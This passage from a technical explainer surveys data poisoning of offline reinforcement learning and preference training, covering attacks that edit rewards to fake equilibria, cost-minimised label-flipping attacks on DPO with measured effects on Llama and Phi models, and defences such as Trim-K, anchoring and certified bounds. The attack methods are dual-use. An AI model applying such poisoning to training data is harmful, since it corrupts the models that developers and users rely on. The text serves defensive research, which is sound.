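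for every other action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other agents' actions, with $\iota$ a small positive margin. The target is then the best choice whatever the others do, so any reasonable agent adopts it. The table above meets this condition. According to the recorded scores, a cook does better by obstructing whether the partner helps (1 soup instead of 0) or obstructs (3 instead of 1).

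Wu and colleagues show how to efficiently find the attack that needs the least editing. The log must contain every combination of actions often enough in every situation, and for some logs the amount of editing needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement for complete data in games between two opponents, where the attacker aims for a weaker result, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In 2022, Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for several agents learning from a fixed log. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) offers one for the related case in which the agents learn from partly corrupted human preferences.

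No analysis of the log alone can undo an arbitrary change of scores, as Everitt and colleagues prove with a short construction. Let $r(s)$ be the true reward in situation $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $C_s$ be the corruption, so that the log shows $C_s(r(s))$. Now imagine a second world in which every true reward is $1 - r(s)$ and the corruption is $C'_s(y) = C_s(1 - y)$. Its log shows

$$C'_s(1 - r(s)) = C_s(r(s))$$

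which is the same number in every situation. Whatever is good in the first world is bad in the second, and a learner can't tell which world it is in. They conclude that in the worst case, any strategy loses at least half as much as the worst possible strategy.

A learner can get around a corrupted score by observing the same score from more than one source. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can recover the true reward if at most $q$ sources are corrupt and each reward is visible either from a source known to be safe or from more than $2q$ sources, since the honest ones then form a majority. In the kitchen, if at most one scorekeeper is dishonest, three separate counts of the soups always reveal the true total. Two are enough when they agree, because a false total would require both scorekeepers to be dishonest. The counts have to be made separately, since three people who copy their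 totals from the same altered spreadsheet provide only one count.

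## Can training tolerate saboteurs without naming them?

A developer with enough separate counts of the soups doesn't need to know in advance which scorekeeper is dishonest. Similarly, a developer can assume that saboteurs control at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data, then use a training method that limits the damage no matter which records they control.

In the earlier example, 75 honest raters gave an answer 8 and 25 saboteurs gave it 0, so a model that learned the average predicted 6. A model that learns the median predicts 8, and would still do so if 49 of the 100 raters were saboteurs. Using the median doesn't require identifying the saboteurs, but 25 honest raters who thought the answer was worthless would have just as little effect on the prediction.

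### Damage that no method can prevent

Tolerance is harder when a model must learn about many situations from one log. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an attacker inspect a log of recorded steps and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with anything. Suppose the log covers 100 combinations of situation and action equally. An attacker who corrupts 1 per cent of the records can rewrite everything the log contains about one combination, and so make blocking the counter look like the best move in the kitchen.

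They prove that the worst-case loss of any method grows at least in proportion to $dH\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the number of features that describe a situation and action (100 in this example). Collecting more data doesn't remove this loss, because the number of records the attacker controls grows in proportion to the log.

If the log covers some actions poorly, the developer also has to know $\varepsilon$ in advance, since no method can adapt to an unknown value. A rare action with a few excellent results may be a real discovery or a fabrication, and the right response depends on how many fabricated records the log could contain. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extends the theory to more flexible models, but its algorithm also requires knowing the amount of corruption.

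### Groups that learn from human preferences

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) gives guarantees of this kind for a single agent learning from preferences. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends them to groups. Each sample contains two recordings of a group of $n$ agents, plus a label for each agent showing which recording that agent prefers. The attacker sees all the samples and may change both recordings and labels in a fraction $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of them.

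The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from this by adding up what each agent could gain from such a change. The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the samples into two halves.
2. Use the first half to fit each agent's rewards, leaving out the samples that fit worst.
3. Find the highest and lowest rewards that remain plausible, given the possible corruption.
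4. Use the second half to estimate, for every set of policies, a cautious value for following it and an optimistic value for each agent's best departure from it.
5. Add up the differences and choose the set of policies with the smallest estimated gap.

How well this works depends on coverage, meaning which behaviour the recordings include. Under uniform coverage, they represent every direction in the space of features. The corruption then adds to the gap an amount of order

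$$Hn\left(\frac{e^{H+\sqrt{\log(n/2\delta\varepsilon)}}}{\xi_R}+\frac{H\sqrt d+\gamma}{\xi_P}\right)\varepsilon$$

where $\xi_R$ and $\xi_P$ measure coverage, $\gamma$ is the noise in the rewards and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. A second term shrinks as the number of samples grows.

Uniform coverage is rare in practice. The weaker condition, unilateral coverage, requires recordings that represent one equilibrium and every way in which a single agent could depart from it. For a pair of cooks, this means seeing the good routine and also what happens when either cook abandons it. The corruption term is then of order

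$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{C_R}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{C_P}}\right)H^{5/2}\,n\,d^{3/4}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

with $C_R$ and $C_P$ again measuring coverage. Reducing corruption from 4 to 1 per cent divides this term by 2, whereas under uniform coverage it would typically divide the corruption term by about 3.

Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows but not its size. Setting those factors to 1 gives a rough estimate. Rewards at each step lie between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$, so the gap cannot exceed $2nH\sqrt d$. With $C_R = C_P = 1$, the second formula stays below that limit only if $\varepsilon < 1/(H^3\sqrt d)$. For a ten-step game with four features, this means fewer than one corrupted sample in 2,000. For a 400-step game of Overcooked, also with four features, it means fewer than one in 128 million. The formula for uniform coverage contains $e^H$. With two agents,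 four features, 1 per cent corruption and good coverage, it exceeds the limit for any game longer than three steps.

One constant in the algorithm for unilateral coverage is explicit. That algorithm keeps every reward function whose average log-probability for the recorded choices is within $\kappa/2$ of the fitted one's, where

$$\kappa = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{m}\log\frac{Hm}{\delta}$$

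and $m$ is the number of samples. In the ten-step game with 1 per cent corruption, the first part is 1.2 however large $m$ is, so the margin is at least 0.6 per comparison. A reward function that rates all recordings as equally good is only 0.69 per comparison worse than perfect prediction. The algorithm could therefore discard it only if the fitted rewards predicted the choices almost perfectly.

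The results are proved mathematically but not tested in experiments. Both procedures for finding a Nash equilibrium would take too long to run because they compare every possible set of policies. A third, faster procedure finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their actions, and has the same $\sqrt\varepsilon$ error.

### A guarantee with experiments behind it

Other researchers have tested guarantees for agents that learn from recorded rewards. *COPA* (2022) divides the recordings into separate parts, trains a policy on each and combines the policies' votes, so one bad recording can affect only one vote. The guarantees held with up to about 0.02 per cent of recordings corrupted for the Atari game Freeway and 0.01 per cent for Breakout.

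Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise during training instead, using a technique from privacy research called differential privacy. The noise limits how much any small set of records can change the resulting policy. If $J$ is the expected total reward, which lies between 0 and $b$, then

$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-p}\bigl(J(\text{clean}) - bq\bigr)$$

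where $p$ and $q$ depend on the noise and on the number of poisoned records. In their experiments, they could guarantee at least half the clean reward with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned. The comparison is with a policy that also had noise added in training, so a developer might start from a weaker policy.

The inequality holds for any environment in which the developer measures $J$, including one that contains a backdoor's trigger. If the clean policy would do well when the trigger is present, the poisoned one must do at least half as well. The developer needs to know that the number of poisoned records is within the limit, but not what the trigger is.

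### How few flipped labels are enough

The simplest attack on preference data is to reverse some of the labels. Researchers have studied it mainly for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

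where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected one.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started from an existing attack that flips 5 per cent of labels to make a model's answers longer. They then looked for a way to get the same effect with fewer flips. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

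| Dataset and model | Longer with 5% flipped | Share flipped by cheaper attack | Longer with cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

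A smaller set of label flips can sometimes have the same effect as a larger one. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, and the preferred answer is one paragraph longer in two comparisons and two paragraphs longer in a third. Flipping that last label changes the model as much as flipping the other two. Such equivalent sets are common when a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

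The theory assumes that the attacker knows the data and the features, and can set the probability of each label to any value. In the experiments, the attacker could also choose from the whole dataset. An annotator who labels 5 per cent of the comparisons could choose only from the ones they received.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied log-linear models, which score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. They found that flipping a preference label shifts the slope of the loss by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. Let $v$ be the difference between the two answers' features. The slope of the loss for one comparison is $-(1-\sigma(z))\beta v$ with the correct label and $\sigma(z)\beta v$ with the label flipped, so the shift is always $\beta v$. To steer training to a chosen model, the attacker needs a set of flips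 whose shifts cancel the slope of the total loss at that model.

Each feature list has length at most 1, so one flip shifts the slope by at most $2\beta$. If the slope at the attacker's target has length $\lVert g\rVert$, the attack needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. A developer can use such limits to rule out some attacks in advance.

In tests on comparisons from Reddit, their algorithms succeeded by flipping 7 of 50 labels and 10 of 401. But the researchers had chosen the flips first and derived the target from them, so a successful attack of that size had to exist. The tests show that an attacker can find such flips, not that 10 are enough whatever the attacker's goal. In later work, the researchers used one of these algorithms to push a model in the opposite direction from honest training. Flipping 48,000 of 160,000 labels still left about 9 per cent of the required shift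 unmatched.

### Training that limits the effect of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defence on the same rule. Each comparison $i$ gets a score, $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, for the possible impact of flipping its label. Reversing a label changes only the sign of $v_i$, so the developer can calculate this score correctly even from poisoned data. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither method involves identifying which labels the attacker flipped.

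For any set of at most $K$ flips among $N$ labels, the slope that Trim-K uses differs from the slope on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. The first fraction is a limit on the error from discarding good data and the second is a limit on the effect of the flips that remain. If training also stays within a bounded region, a limit on the change in the finished model follows.

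This doesn't prove that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. Under ordinary DPO, $K$ flips can shift the slope by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the bound for Trim-K. The experiments confirm that whether trimming helps depends on the data and the attack.

The main experiment flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 Reddit comparisons in one of three ways: at random, by choosing those with the highest impact, or to steer the model towards a target. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model's preferences among 100 candidate answers and those of a model trained on clean data. Lower is better, and 0 means the preferences are identical. "Anchored" methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

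| Method | No attack | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Anchored DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Anchored Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO (for shifts in the data) | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

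Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the labels it removes. But it discarded only 42 per cent of the comparisons flipped by the targeted attack, and the result was worse than with no defence. Anchoring provided most of the protection against this attack, and trimming added a little. WDPO, an older method, did better still, but it also moved the model furthest when there was no attack.

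The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, so the developer's assumptions about the attacker matter.

In the no-attack column, the developer correctly assumes no labels were flipped. When the researchers set $K$ to 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018. In smaller tests on three datasets, anchored trimming helped against targeted attacks that flipped 20 or 30 per cent of labels. When the attack flipped 5 per cent, anchored trimming left the model further from the clean one than ordinary DPO did.

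The evidence for the attack covers a wider range of models than the evidence for the defence. To test the attack, Kusaka and colleagues trained whole language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The defence's guarantee applies only to log-linear models, and the experiments on the defence used only such models and a few very small networks.

### Choosing between tolerance and detection

Tolerance can work when there is too little evidence to detect saboteurs, as when every contributor appears only once or each comparison has a single label. It also avoids the risk of accusing an honest person. It therefore suits a dataset that the developer will use once, with many small contributors and little expected corruption. Detection is more useful when a few people supply much of the data and will supply more, because a saboteur whose records are merely tolerated can still contribute to the next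 dataset, and perhaps be paid for it.

The share of corrupted data can be much larger than the share of saboteurs, especially when contributors work in teams. In the simulated kitchen, a quarter of the cooks are saboteurs, but they take part in 44 per cent of the games. If each sample compares two games chosen at random, about 69 per cent of samples include a saboteur's play, well above the multi-agent theory's limit of one half. If exchange values let the developer remove 15 of the 25 saboteurs and no honest cooks, that share would fall to about 40 per cent. This is within the limit, but the theory's bound would still be far too loose to be useful.

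A developer can use detection to remove the worst contributors and tolerance to limit the damage from those that detection misses. But if detection also removes honest people with unusual habits, it can leave gaps in coverage, which weaken the guarantee. Capping each person's share of the data helps set $\varepsilon$. If nobody may supply more than 1 per cent and the developer is confident that there are at most three saboteurs, $\varepsilon$ is at most 3 per cent. A saboteur can get around the cap by contributing under several names unless the developer checks identities.

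Knowing which samples came from the same source can help training tolerate saboteurs, even if the developer never accuses anyone. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider sources that each supply $k$ samples, with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sources malicious. When the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the best achievable error is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt k$. The error with 100 samples per source is therefore about a tenth of the error with one, because a saboteur's batch can differ only slightly from honest batches without standing out. If honest sources differ from one another, that difference adds to the error, and larger batches don't remove it.

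The choice of method also determines which honest data the developer loses. Trim-K doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't single out people with minority opinions, but it discards comparisons between very different answers, which may be the most informative. The multi-agent method discards the samples that fit worst, which may come from honest dissenters. A developer who knows who supplied each sample could check what share of each annotator's samples is discarded. If the method discards 5 per cent of all samples but 40 per cent of one person's, someone should read that person's work before deciding whether it is sabotage or honest disagreement.
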